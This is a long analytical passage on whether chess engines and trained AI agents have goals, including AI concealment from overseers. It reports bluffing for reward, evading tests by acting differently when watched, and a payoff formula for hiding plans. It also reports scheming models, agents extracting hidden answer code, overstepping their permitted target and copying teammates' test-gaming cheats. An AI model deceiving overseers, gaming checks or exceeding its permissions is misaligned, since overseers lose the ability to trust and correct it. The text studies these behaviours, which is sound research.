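Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 150 Chinese games of Werewolf by 12 models and found that werewolves expressed both certainty and uncertainty more than ordinary villagers did. Five language models acting as judges told the two apart with 61% to 70% accuracy. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined the video game Among Us, where hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out. It classified over 90% of the impostors' deception as vague or misleading statements and about 2% as false ones, with little difference between games they won and games they lost.

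Training a model on wins can fail to produce a strategy, such as concealment, that would help it win. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, gave a model a reward of 1 when its side won and 0 otherwise. At Werewolf, the average reward rose to 0.88 during training and then fell back to 0.38. At Avalon, another hidden-role game, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Rewarding the model for identifying hidden roles worked much better, raising one model's accuracy in Avalon from 55% to 78%. A single result at the end of a long conversation gives little information about which remark won the game, though larger models may learn more from it than the small ones tested here.

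### Hiding from an examiner

In all these games the player hides something from an opponent. Omohundro's robot would have to hide its plans from the person who can unplug it, who is more like an examiner than an opponent.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a case in which the examiner is a program that hands out rewards. They asked language models whether a piece of code was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward $b$, because the reward program did not check it. The answer "buggy" earned $r$, but only if the model also supplied an input that made the code fail. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, an honest answer about buggy code earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$, so honesty pays when

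$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

One of their models started with $p=0.735$, so the reward for finding a bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Across seven combinations of model and task, no training run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, but most runs well below it did. Just below the threshold, a model could avoid this outcome if it got better at finding bugs before bluffing became dominant. A very high reward for finding bugs caused the opposite error. When it was three times the reward for a bluff, both code models called about half the correct programs buggy.

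On a logic task, models that had collapsed into bluffing still held the right answer internally. Bottman and Oblomkov could recover it from the network's activity with a simple classifier they had fitted before the training. As in Kuhn's game, the payoffs were enough to produce bluffing.

Lehman and colleagues' collection includes a stranger case from Charles Ofria, a biologist and computer scientist at Michigan State University. He was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. To isolate the effect he was studying, he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If it was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

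Replication rates stayed level for a time and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly once they were back in the main population. Nobody had rewarded concealment, and the organisms had no concept of a test or a tester. Mutants that happened to stop replicating on those inputs survived the test, which eliminated those that replicated at their real speed.

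Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one, which removed the cue. Replication rates kept rising, though more slowly. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Like Kuhn's player with a jack, it acted at random, so a single observation could not show what it would usually do.

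### What concealment from an overseer requires

The calculation for the off switch extends to concealment. As before, let $p$ be the player's chance of winning if nobody interferes and $u$ its score for being shut down. Suppose an overseer will switch it off with probability $q_1$ after learning of its plan and $q_0$ otherwise, and that hiding the plan lowers its chance of winning by $h$. Hiding is then the better choice when

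$$(q_1-q_0)(p-u)>h.$$

With $p=0.8$, $u=0$, $q_1=0.1$ and $q_0=0.02$, concealment is worth up to 0.064 of a win.

Concealment can help a player win only if the overseer acts on its beliefs in a way that changes the outcome. The player must also be able to keep those beliefs wrong, which usually means behaving differently when observed. Ofria's second round shows that behaving at random can be enough if the overseer looks only once. Stockfish meets neither condition, since its search contains no overseer and its moves are visible.

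Before a planning program can choose concealment because it helps it win, it has to represent what the overseer believes, or at least what its own behaviour reveals. The poker program Pluribus does something like this when it accounts for what its bets reveal about its cards. Selection can produce concealment without any such representation. It needs only a test that removes some candidates and a difference, even an accidental one, between the test and other situations.

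That makes tests a doubtful way of finding out what a system will do. MIRI argues that people's behaviour in a board game "where they know you're watching" can't show whether they would abuse power. Ofria's organisms knew nothing, but his test still misled him. He finally solved the problem by no longer relying on a separate test. Instead, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleted any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. He could safely wait for an organism's faster replication to show up there, because a fast-copying program does no harm before someone deletes it.

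## What it means to say a chess program wants to win

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess-playing computer to explain when it makes sense to credit a machine with beliefs and desires. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) compares three ways for an opponent to predict the computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent would trace the electricity through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopelessly impractical. From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program's instructions by hand, but by 1971 the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the computer wants checkmate, knows the rules and the position, and will choose the most rational move, and then works out what that move is.

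In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of reasoning that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows that doing so could lead to losing its rook, and it doesn't want that. Reasoning like this seldom picks out a single move, but it can narrow a few dozen legal moves to about half a dozen.

Dennett argues that assuming a chess computer wants to win gives its opponent predictions that no other practical method would. He doesn't think that a thing wants something whenever that description happens to fit. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this only lets us predict that the lectern will stay put, which we already knew. People can choose whether to treat something as having beliefs and desires, but whether the resulting predictions come true is an objective matter.

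The stance lets us predict the computer's moves, but leaves open whether it is conscious or feels anything. Dennett called the computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the machine can only play chess. In a 2007 essay quoted that year in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue*, he wrote that existing computers can't be bored, embarrassed or anxious about losing.

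The intentional stance also doesn't justify predicting that the computer will protect its off switch. In "True Believers", Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to ascribe to a system. We assume it believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. We then assume it desires whatever it believes to be the best means to its other ends. A chess computer receives only moves, so under these rules we ascribe to it no belief about a switch and therefore no desire to guard one. Omohundro's robot sees the roboticist coming and knows what unplugging does, so we ascribe both the belief and the desire to it.

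Dennett also explains why it is hard to say what a simple machine's desires are about. A thermostat that we might describe as wanting a warmer room could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we attached it to different inputs and outputs. If we gave it an eye that could spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would be much harder to use for anything else, and much clearer that its states concern the temperature of that particular room. A chess engine is closer to the simple thermostat. It would make the same moves whether its operator was playing for fun, for money or for somebody's life, so its design does little to settle what "winning" would mean outside the game.

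### The minimax player and the lookup table

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compares two tic-tac-toe players in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One applies minimax to the position and the rules to find the best move. The other looks up the position in a table that lists a move for every position. If somebody filled in the table by running minimax on every position, the two would play every game identically.

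Shah then reverses the rule, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. Suppose X holds squares 1 and 2, O holds 4 and 5, and it is X's turn.

```
X X 3
O O 6
7 8 9
```

Under the ordinary rule, the lookup table and the minimax player both take square 3 and win. Under the reversed rule, the lookup table still takes square 3, which now loses at once. The minimax player recalculates and finds that 6 also loses, a few moves later, and that 7, 8 and 9 each lead to a draw, so it plays one of those three. Shah says the minimax player looks as if it is "trying to win", while the lookup table does not.

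To say that a system has a goal is to predict what it will do in new situations. For example, the claim that an AI will resist being switched off is a prediction about what it will do the first time someone tries. Past behaviour alone can't show whether such a prediction is right, because two systems that have behaved identically so far may behave differently when something changes.

Shah excludes goals such as the table's goal of following the table, but admits that he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. He also says that searching for good actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing a goal. Many people pursue goals without any goal written into their brains, and a program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A is not pursuing a goal in the relevant sense.

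He also cautions that people may say a system is pursuing a goal because they know too little about it to have a better model. For example, someone who knows only that OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, "wants to win" would expect it to cope well with tactics it never met in training, while someone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can guess that it will cope badly. If ignorance is the only reason for ascribing a goal, we should trust the ascription least in extreme and unfamiliar situations, and arguments about superintelligence are all about such situations.

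The minimax player passes Shah's test only because somebody programs the new rule into it. If the two people at the board agreed to reverse the rule but nobody edited the program, it would take square 3, as the table does. This matters for chess engines because their programmers write the rules into the code.

Nearly every chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, and the assumption that an engine will play to win still predicts its moves well. Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, proposed a version of chess that would be a harder test of this assumption, which Dennett discusses in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*. It places the major pieces at random along the back row at the start of each game. This makes almost all memorised openings useless, including those in an engine's opening book, but the engine's search would work as before.

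Reversing the result of checkmate would cause more trouble. If a programmer changed the score for checkmate in Stockfish, the search would avoid giving mate whenever it found one. But the neural network that scores positions learned from ordinary chess, so it would probably still favour positions where the enemy king was exposed, as the old goal required. If three in a row became a loss in tic-tac-toe, MENACE, the matchbox machine, would keep making the moves that used to win until its operator had removed enough beads.

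### Many objectives, the same moves

*The Problem*, a 2025 essay from MIRI, presents Stockfish as behaving in a goal-oriented way. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It points out that after training, a chess bot gets no reward for winning and no feedback for losing. It also points out that the bot doesn't know that the boards it receives come from the same game, doesn't protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, and never seeks out more games to win more.

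The lack of reward is a weak objection, because the minimax player passes Shah's test without ever being rewarded. The post's main argument is much better. The post accepts that the bot optimises winning, or something close to it, within the set of legal moves. But many objectives would recommend the same legal moves, only a few of those would amount to "trying to win" in the wider world, and training on chess gives no reason to expect one of those few.

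The table below compares four objectives that could all lead to the same play on the board, and shows what each would favour if the program could also act on its computer.

| Objective | Edit the stored position into a won one | Stay switched on until the game ends | Start another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win this game by any means | Yes | Yes | No |
| Win this game by legal moves | No | Yes | No |
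| Win as many games as possible by any means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On each turn, pick the legal move with the best evaluation | No | No | No |

You could not distinguish these possibilities from a record of a million games. The last row is the closest to how Stockfish works, and it gives the program no reason to do anything except choose a move. So the post is right that we haven't established that the program is "trying to win" outside the game.

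The post goes further and takes the bot's behaviour as evidence that it lacks the goal of winning. It argues that many real-world actions would help a chess bot win, and that the bot ignores them "not for a lack of intelligence". But the bot cannot take those actions and has no model of what they would do, so its failure to bribe the arbiter is not evidence of how it would rank bribery if it could consider it. The better conclusion is that there is no answer to how a standard engine would rank bribery, because nothing in the engine assigns a value to such actions.

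A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* replied in the comments that the chess example was meant to answer two objections MIRI often hears from the general public: that AI will never beat people at cognitive tasks, and that it will never pursue a goal robustly over a long time. Computers almost always beat people at chess, which is a cognitive task, and an engine seems to pursue one goal throughout a long game. The example is an existence proof. If a program can be superhuman at a game with $n$ variables, it is plausible that one could eventually be superhuman at a game with $100n$. The staff member had never heard anyone at MIRI say that enough optimisation would make a chess bot dangerous.

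The same staff member offered a different explanation, that chess programs are safe because they have a very small action space, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". A chess program can output only moves of a piece to a square, so a person could list every possible output in advance and check that none is dangerous. A general system has far too many possible outputs for anyone to do this.

This explanation is sound for chess, but a list of outputs helps only if whoever checks it knows what each output does. The tic-tac-toe network in Austin could output only squares, and some of those squares crashed the opposing programs. The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters, not the number of outputs. They predicted that a language model trained to play chess might become good at it without acquiring any desire to win, because nothing in the training would reward that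 desire.

The two sides hardly disagree about chess programs, since both expect Stockfish to keep playing chess and do nothing else. They disagree about whether broad training would turn "winning" into a goal that extends beyond the game. The existence proof concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that this would happen. Nate Soares of MIRI argues that it would, because skill at long tasks goes together with wanting, in a purely behavioural sense. His claim is about trained agents, so more facts about chess engines won't settle it.

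### Following instructions

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, has a more basic objection to saying that computers want things. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, which follows simple instructions and has no wants or desires.

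Fortnow knows that simple instructions can produce behaviour that nobody can foresee. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine, from a program's code, whether its output has a given interesting property. But Fortnow warns against treating our inability to understand an algorithm as evidence that it has desires. He argues that if an AI seems to pursue goals, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

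Some of his readers replied that following instructions at a low level might count as agency when described at a higher level. One asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation and, if not, why computation couldn't produce something with desires.

Both descriptions can be true of the minimax player, which follows a few lines of instructions and also blocks its opponent because every other move loses. Dennett's chess computer was also a machine following instructions, and he used it because its "desires" needed nothing more. So Fortnow's premise is correct, but it doesn't rule out goals in the sense Shah's test requires. A goal that comes entirely from training could still lead a system to stop people from switching it off.

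This reply doesn't answer all of Fortnow's objection. He acknowledges that the book first says only that we can reason about AI *as though* it had desires, but he complains that later chapters treat it as having preferences and acting in its own interest. The intentional stance allows us to reason as though AI had desires, but only where the resulting predictions have some support. For each new prediction, we need a reason to think that the system's goal extends that far, and the fact that nobody can follow its code isn't such a reason. Shah gives much the same warning.

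### HAL and the instinct to survive

An essay on the website Human Progress discusses HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills crew members who plan to disconnect it. The essay argues that people expect such behaviour from intelligent machines because, until recently, the only goal-directed agents they knew were products of natural selection. Animals have a drive to survive because natural selection favours those that survive and reproduce. Machines designed by people did not evolve this way, so there is no reason to expect them to have the drive unless somebody breeds AI systems in an unsupervised contest for survival or lets them replicate in the wild.

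The essay uses chess as its simple case and accepts the intentional stance towards a chess program, but describes the program's goal as "circumscribed, myopic, and boxed into one particular game". A chess engine that is about to give mate doesn't resist being switched off, even though it can't give mate while unplugged. The essay recommends that designers give all AI systems conditional goals of this kind, such as doing a task only while running and always subject to further instructions.

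This argument is right about chess engines and that intelligence doesn't bring a fear of death with it. Dennett's account of ascribing desires fits the essay's view of evolution. He would rely on natural selection to justify assuming that creatures on a distant planet don't normally desire their own destruction. A chess computer is designed rather than evolved, and its designers gave it the goals of chess.

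But Dennett's rules let us ascribe a desire for survival in two ways. We ascribe it to people as a basic desire, which needs no further reason. We can also ascribe it to anything that believes it must survive to get something else it wants, as a means to that end. The essay's evolutionary argument undermines only the basic desire, while Omohundro's argument relies only on survival as a means. The tic-tac-toe program described earlier has no evolutionary history or instincts, yet it breaks its off switch.

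The essay's stronger point is therefore that if an AI's goals really applied only while it was running, shutting it down would take away nothing it valued. The essay recommends adding a clause that sets the system's reward to zero for any resistance. This is the kind of penalty on interference that Soares and his co-authors expected to work poorly. Training would also have to produce goals with this limit, and it may not produce the goals that the designers intended.

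### Strong chess without explicit search

A neural network can play strong chess without a search written by a programmer. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15 billion or so estimates. To play, the program predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and chooses the move with the highest.

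The largest network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, and 2299 against bots. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from positions in its training data. It has to generalise to new boards in almost every game, so it is not a lookup table of positions it has seen.

These networks also behave in a way we would not expect from a player that wants to win. When several moves all seem certain to win, the networks give those moves the same top score and may choose among them almost at random. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. The networks have no memory of their earlier moves, so they might switch from one winning plan to another, and the longer game gives them more chances to make a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues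 warn that the networks might draw or even lose from such positions.

Each network is better described as picking a move with a high predicted chance of winning. In a won position, this differs from trying to finish the game. The failure to finish comes from the training data, in which Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took. They fixed it by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

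### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network might work out future moves internally even without an external search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in the chess engine Leela by removing its tree search and studying only the network that suggests moves.

The test used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook moves to h4 to give checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 before it moves the knight.

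To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered position, for instance one with a piece missing, and copied its internal activity for a single square into the run on the original position. If the probability of the correct move dropped sharply, that square's original activity held information the network needed. The square where the player's *next* move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the middle layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. For the most important unrelated square, the equivalent drop was from 50% to about 37%.

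The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the square of a future move back to the square of the immediate move. They then trained a simple classifier to read the player's next move from the network's internal activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a similar classifier on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues didn't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, or that it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does consider alternatives. When he disrupted the squares needed for one winning line, the network often switched to another. He also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though these depended heavily on the type of position. *Mastering Chess with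 a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) reports that a newer Leela network finds grandmaster Nigel Short's famous long king march.

Look-ahead is evidence about how a network chooses moves, but only indirect evidence about whether it wants to win. A network that works out consequences is less like Shah's table, so we have more reason to expect it to play well in new positions. But Leela's network learned its look-ahead for ordinary chess, and we can't simply give it a reversed rule, as we can with minimax. The experiments also let it choose only chess moves, so they can't show what it would favour outside chess.

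Later work on the same network separates finding a win from choosing it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that each layer of the network would have played. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move and the final layer replaced it. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, and in 97% of cases the network's own estimate of the result was higher for the winning move than for the one it played.

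Most of the winning moves in these puzzles involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that its later layers increasingly favour safe play. When they adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. Training would have favoured the winning move in almost all of these positions, but the positions had probably never come up. The network had learned a general preference for safety, which usually helps it win but kept it from winning here.

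An opponent who assumed that the network wanted to win would therefore predict the wrong move in these positions, and would do better to assume that it preferred safe ones. The assumption that it wants to win works better for the complete engine, because Leela finds the winning moves again with enough search.

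## Whether trained AI agents resemble game programs

Omohundro's robot has three things that chess engines lack: actions that affect the world beyond the board, a model of the people and hardware around it, and an objective that still applies outside the game. Language-model agents now have the first two. The third is harder to establish, because programmers write an engine's objective into its code, while an agent's goals, if it has any, come from training.

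Even with only a few tools, a coding agent may be able to do more things to a computer than anyone could list. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents five tools, which let them list files, read a file, write a file, run some tests and submit their work with a note. A typical chess position offers many more moves than that, but the agents could write any program to a file and execute it by running the tests.

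A language model also has a broader world model than a game program. The tic-tac-toe program can take account of an off switch only if a programmer adds the switch to its game tree, whereas a language model learns from text that often mentions operators, audits and off switches. A chess engine works out consequences with a separate search, but a language model predicts them with the same network that writes its next command. Those predictions may be incomplete or wrong.

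Stockfish's search uses a score that programmers gave it. A language-model agent has no such score, and at least three things could be considered its objective. The model is first trained to predict the next word of human writing. Reinforcement learning then makes behaviour more likely if it earned a reward, for instance for code that passes tests. Finally, a user gives the agent a task. These objectives can differ. The user may want code that works, while training rewarded code that passed the tests, and the human writing describes both honest and dishonest programmers.

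### How a trained goal comes apart from the objective

In the platform game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2021, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it, rewarding the agent only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right end of every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded.

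Getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not teach the agent one goal rather than the other. The reward was correct, so the failure is not specification gaming. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training. When given far more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, treating a means as an end. In principle, an agent could come to value staying switched on in the same way, if staying on had always helped during training. It would then have the basic desire for survival that the Human Progress essay attributes only to evolved creatures, but the key experiment is far from showing that this happens.

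Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking came up earlier, draws a more general lesson about reward. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, an agent with network weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and earns reward $R$, and the training procedure then changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent gave to that action and $\eta$ is a small constant. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, and a larger reward makes the change larger. The reward sets the size of the change, but the rule does not tell the agent to want reward, or even to represent it. Turner concludes that reward is not what a trained system aims at. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action.

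MENACE is the clearest case of a trained system that doesn't aim at reward, since nothing in its matchboxes represents winning. But Turner's argument doesn't show that a trained system can never aim at reward. A language model's training data includes text about reinforcement learning, so training could strengthen a computation of the form "find out what earns reward here and do it".

### What training selects and what it starts from

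*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, fits these possibilities into one scheme. It treats an agent's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions, and predicts that a pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions are predicted to lead to some result. That result can be large, such as money, or small, such as a closing bracket after an opening one. Like Dennett's intentional stance, the scheme is a way of predicting behaviour, and it doesn't claim that the network contains a part structured like a motivation.

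The essay's example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that grades its work. Some of the tests are wrong, so an agent that wants only to pass the correct tests will earn less than one that wants to pass them all. Which motivations training strengthens also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose it wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Training strengthens this motivation if the agent's best method is to pass tests, but not if it can edit the log without changing the reward that training uses.

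Three kinds of motivation earn as much as possible in this setting.

- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something else close to the process that gives patterns their influence.
- A schemer wants something that lies beyond training, such as a great many paperclips in the distant future. It earns reward because that keeps it in use.
- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motivations and habits that together earn a high reward, although none of them would do so alone.

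All three could write the same code in training, but they would respond differently to being switched off. The schemer has the same reason as the chess robot to stay on, because its goal lies in the future. A fitness-seeker cares about a shutdown only if it affects the reward or influence it seeks. A kludge's response depends on which of its habits the situation triggers. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the main reason to ask about motivations is that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use.

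Selection is only half of the scheme. The other half is how likely each pattern was to begin with, and a crude calculation shows why both matter. Suppose one test in twenty is wrong, and each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by the share of tests it passes. A pattern that aims at correct code passes 95%, and one that aims at passing tests passes them all. If the first starts with 1,000 times the influence of the second, then after $n$ rounds

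$$\frac{\text{influence of the test-passer}}{\text{influence of the correct coder}}=\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{1}{0.95}\right)^{n}.$$

After 100 rounds the correct coder still has about six times as much influence as the test-passer, but after 200 the test-passer has more than 28 times as much as the correct coder. Real training is far messier, but the same agent could look well behaved or badly behaved depending on the length of its training.

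According to the essay, today's models are still strongly shaped by their starting point. Many probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying certain cheats that training would have rewarded, so they stay close to the behaviour they learned from human text. Among other considerations, the large number of possible long-term goals favours schemers if one is willing to count them, though Thorstad's warning about counting applies here too. Narrow habits are quicker to act on than long chains of reasoning, which favours kludges. However, general motivations cope better with new tasks, so varied training should strengthen them.

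Existing models give some support to the patchwork. The essay cites a model that Anthropic researchers used to study reward hacking, which is specification gaming by a system scored through reward or automatic checks. The model pursued reward hacking when writing code but behaved as intended in conversation. An older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, schemed on behalf of animal welfare in certain contexts that concerned animals, and on behalf of harmlessness in certain others, but rarely did so in general. Neither model resembles a chess engine, which has the same objective in every position.

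Two things complicate the scheme. Developers test a model before releasing it and retrain it if they dislike the results, so a pattern that earns full reward can still be trained away. The follow-up also acknowledges that it leaves out an important factor, the effect of an agent's own reflection. An agent that thinks about its motivations may end up with different ones, and we couldn't tell which by counting past rewards.

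### Soares on long tasks

Nate Soares proposed in 2023 that one can skip much of this and look at what an AI manages to do. AI systems were then poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and they didn't seem to want much. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. He used "wanting" only to describe observable behaviour, in which a system keeps redirecting itself towards some target whatever obstacles it meets.

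Soares claimed that a system that finishes a long task would want something, though he did not say it would want what its developers trained it to achieve. His reason is that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long task completely in advance. A plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result of the first experiment, then for every result of the next. A system that finishes the work must instead find a new approach each time the old one fails.

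Critics answered that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing if someone flips the board over, swaps two pieces or refuses to carry out its moves. They concluded that either long-range planning doesn't require wanting, or a chess program counts as wanting to win, in which case we can't infer how a system behaves in the world from the fact that it wants something. Soares had partly anticipated this objection. He regarded an engine's ability to reach checkmate however its opponent plays as a modest case of want-like behaviour that differs from a human's in degree.

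A second objection is more serious. Suppose a system gives excellent advice on how to get either X or Y, depending on which the user asks about. Because it reorients after setbacks, it wants whatever its user asks for by Soares's definition, and the user can change what it wants by typing a different request. The argument about shutdown requires the system to keep wanting the same thing after the user changes their mind. People, too, can pursue a project stubbornly for a month, drop it when circumstances change, and never treat it as the purpose of their life.

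It is also unclear which part of a system has to have the goal. Stockfish starts a new search on every turn, and a program could similarly prompt a language model at each step for the action that would best achieve X. No single answer would involve a long-term goal. Defenders of Soares replied that the relevant unit is then the whole loop, which keeps pursuing X and could encounter an off switch as any other agent could.

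One critic at the time predicted instead that AI systems would learn to do long tasks without acquiring goals that carry over from one situation to another. The two camps never agreed on how to measure such goals. Both expected AI systems to do longer tasks, and there is now a good deal of evidence about that prediction.

### Longer tasks and broken rules

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures long tasks with what it calls a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes. In simplified form, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

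$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly its success falls off. The time horizon is $h$, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

METR finds that horizons have doubled at roughly regular intervals. It put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty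 in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A horizon of 16 hours measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent sticks to a goal. Agents usually finish much faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a person builds up in steps. But METR doesn't count a string of separate short tasks as a long one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem, which is close to what Soares had in mind. In this limited sense, agents have become much more persistent.

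It is harder to say whether AI agents have become more willing to break rules. METR checks its runs for cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating. Its researchers also believe that the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats.

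A more capable model does not always break rules more often. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable, never did.

OpenAI designed that test after an incident with an earlier system. A developer can train against behaviour it knows to look for, so a score of zero may not carry over to other opportunities to break rules. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the idea that skill at long tasks comes with rule-breaking. A system that stays within its authorised target can still search persistently for ways to succeed there. Soares could accept that, since he predicts that AI systems will want things, not that they will disobey, but the argument about off switches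 depends on disobedience as well.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid's experiments show in more detail when agents break a rule. Vaid ran 17 experiments on a total of 20,111 agents, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that singled out test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or write "ABORT" and explain why. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer when given the faulty test's input.

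Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, writing their own code to do so, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and nobody had planted a cheat in it. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that submissions that pass the visible tests count as accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

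That sentence could lead a relentless optimiser to cheat. An agent that wants its work accepted, but doesn't know how acceptance is decided, has little reason to cheat until someone tells it that the visible tests decide. The high rate of cheating after an accepted cheat is also consistent with a relentless optimiser, because the label shows that cheating works.

Other results don't fit this picture well. Most agents also copied a cheat that was marked as rejected in the record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have learned to avoid the method. Warnings greatly reduced cheating, although they didn't change what the tests rewarded. When one teammate had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents also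 cheated. After one warning from an honest teammate, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did.

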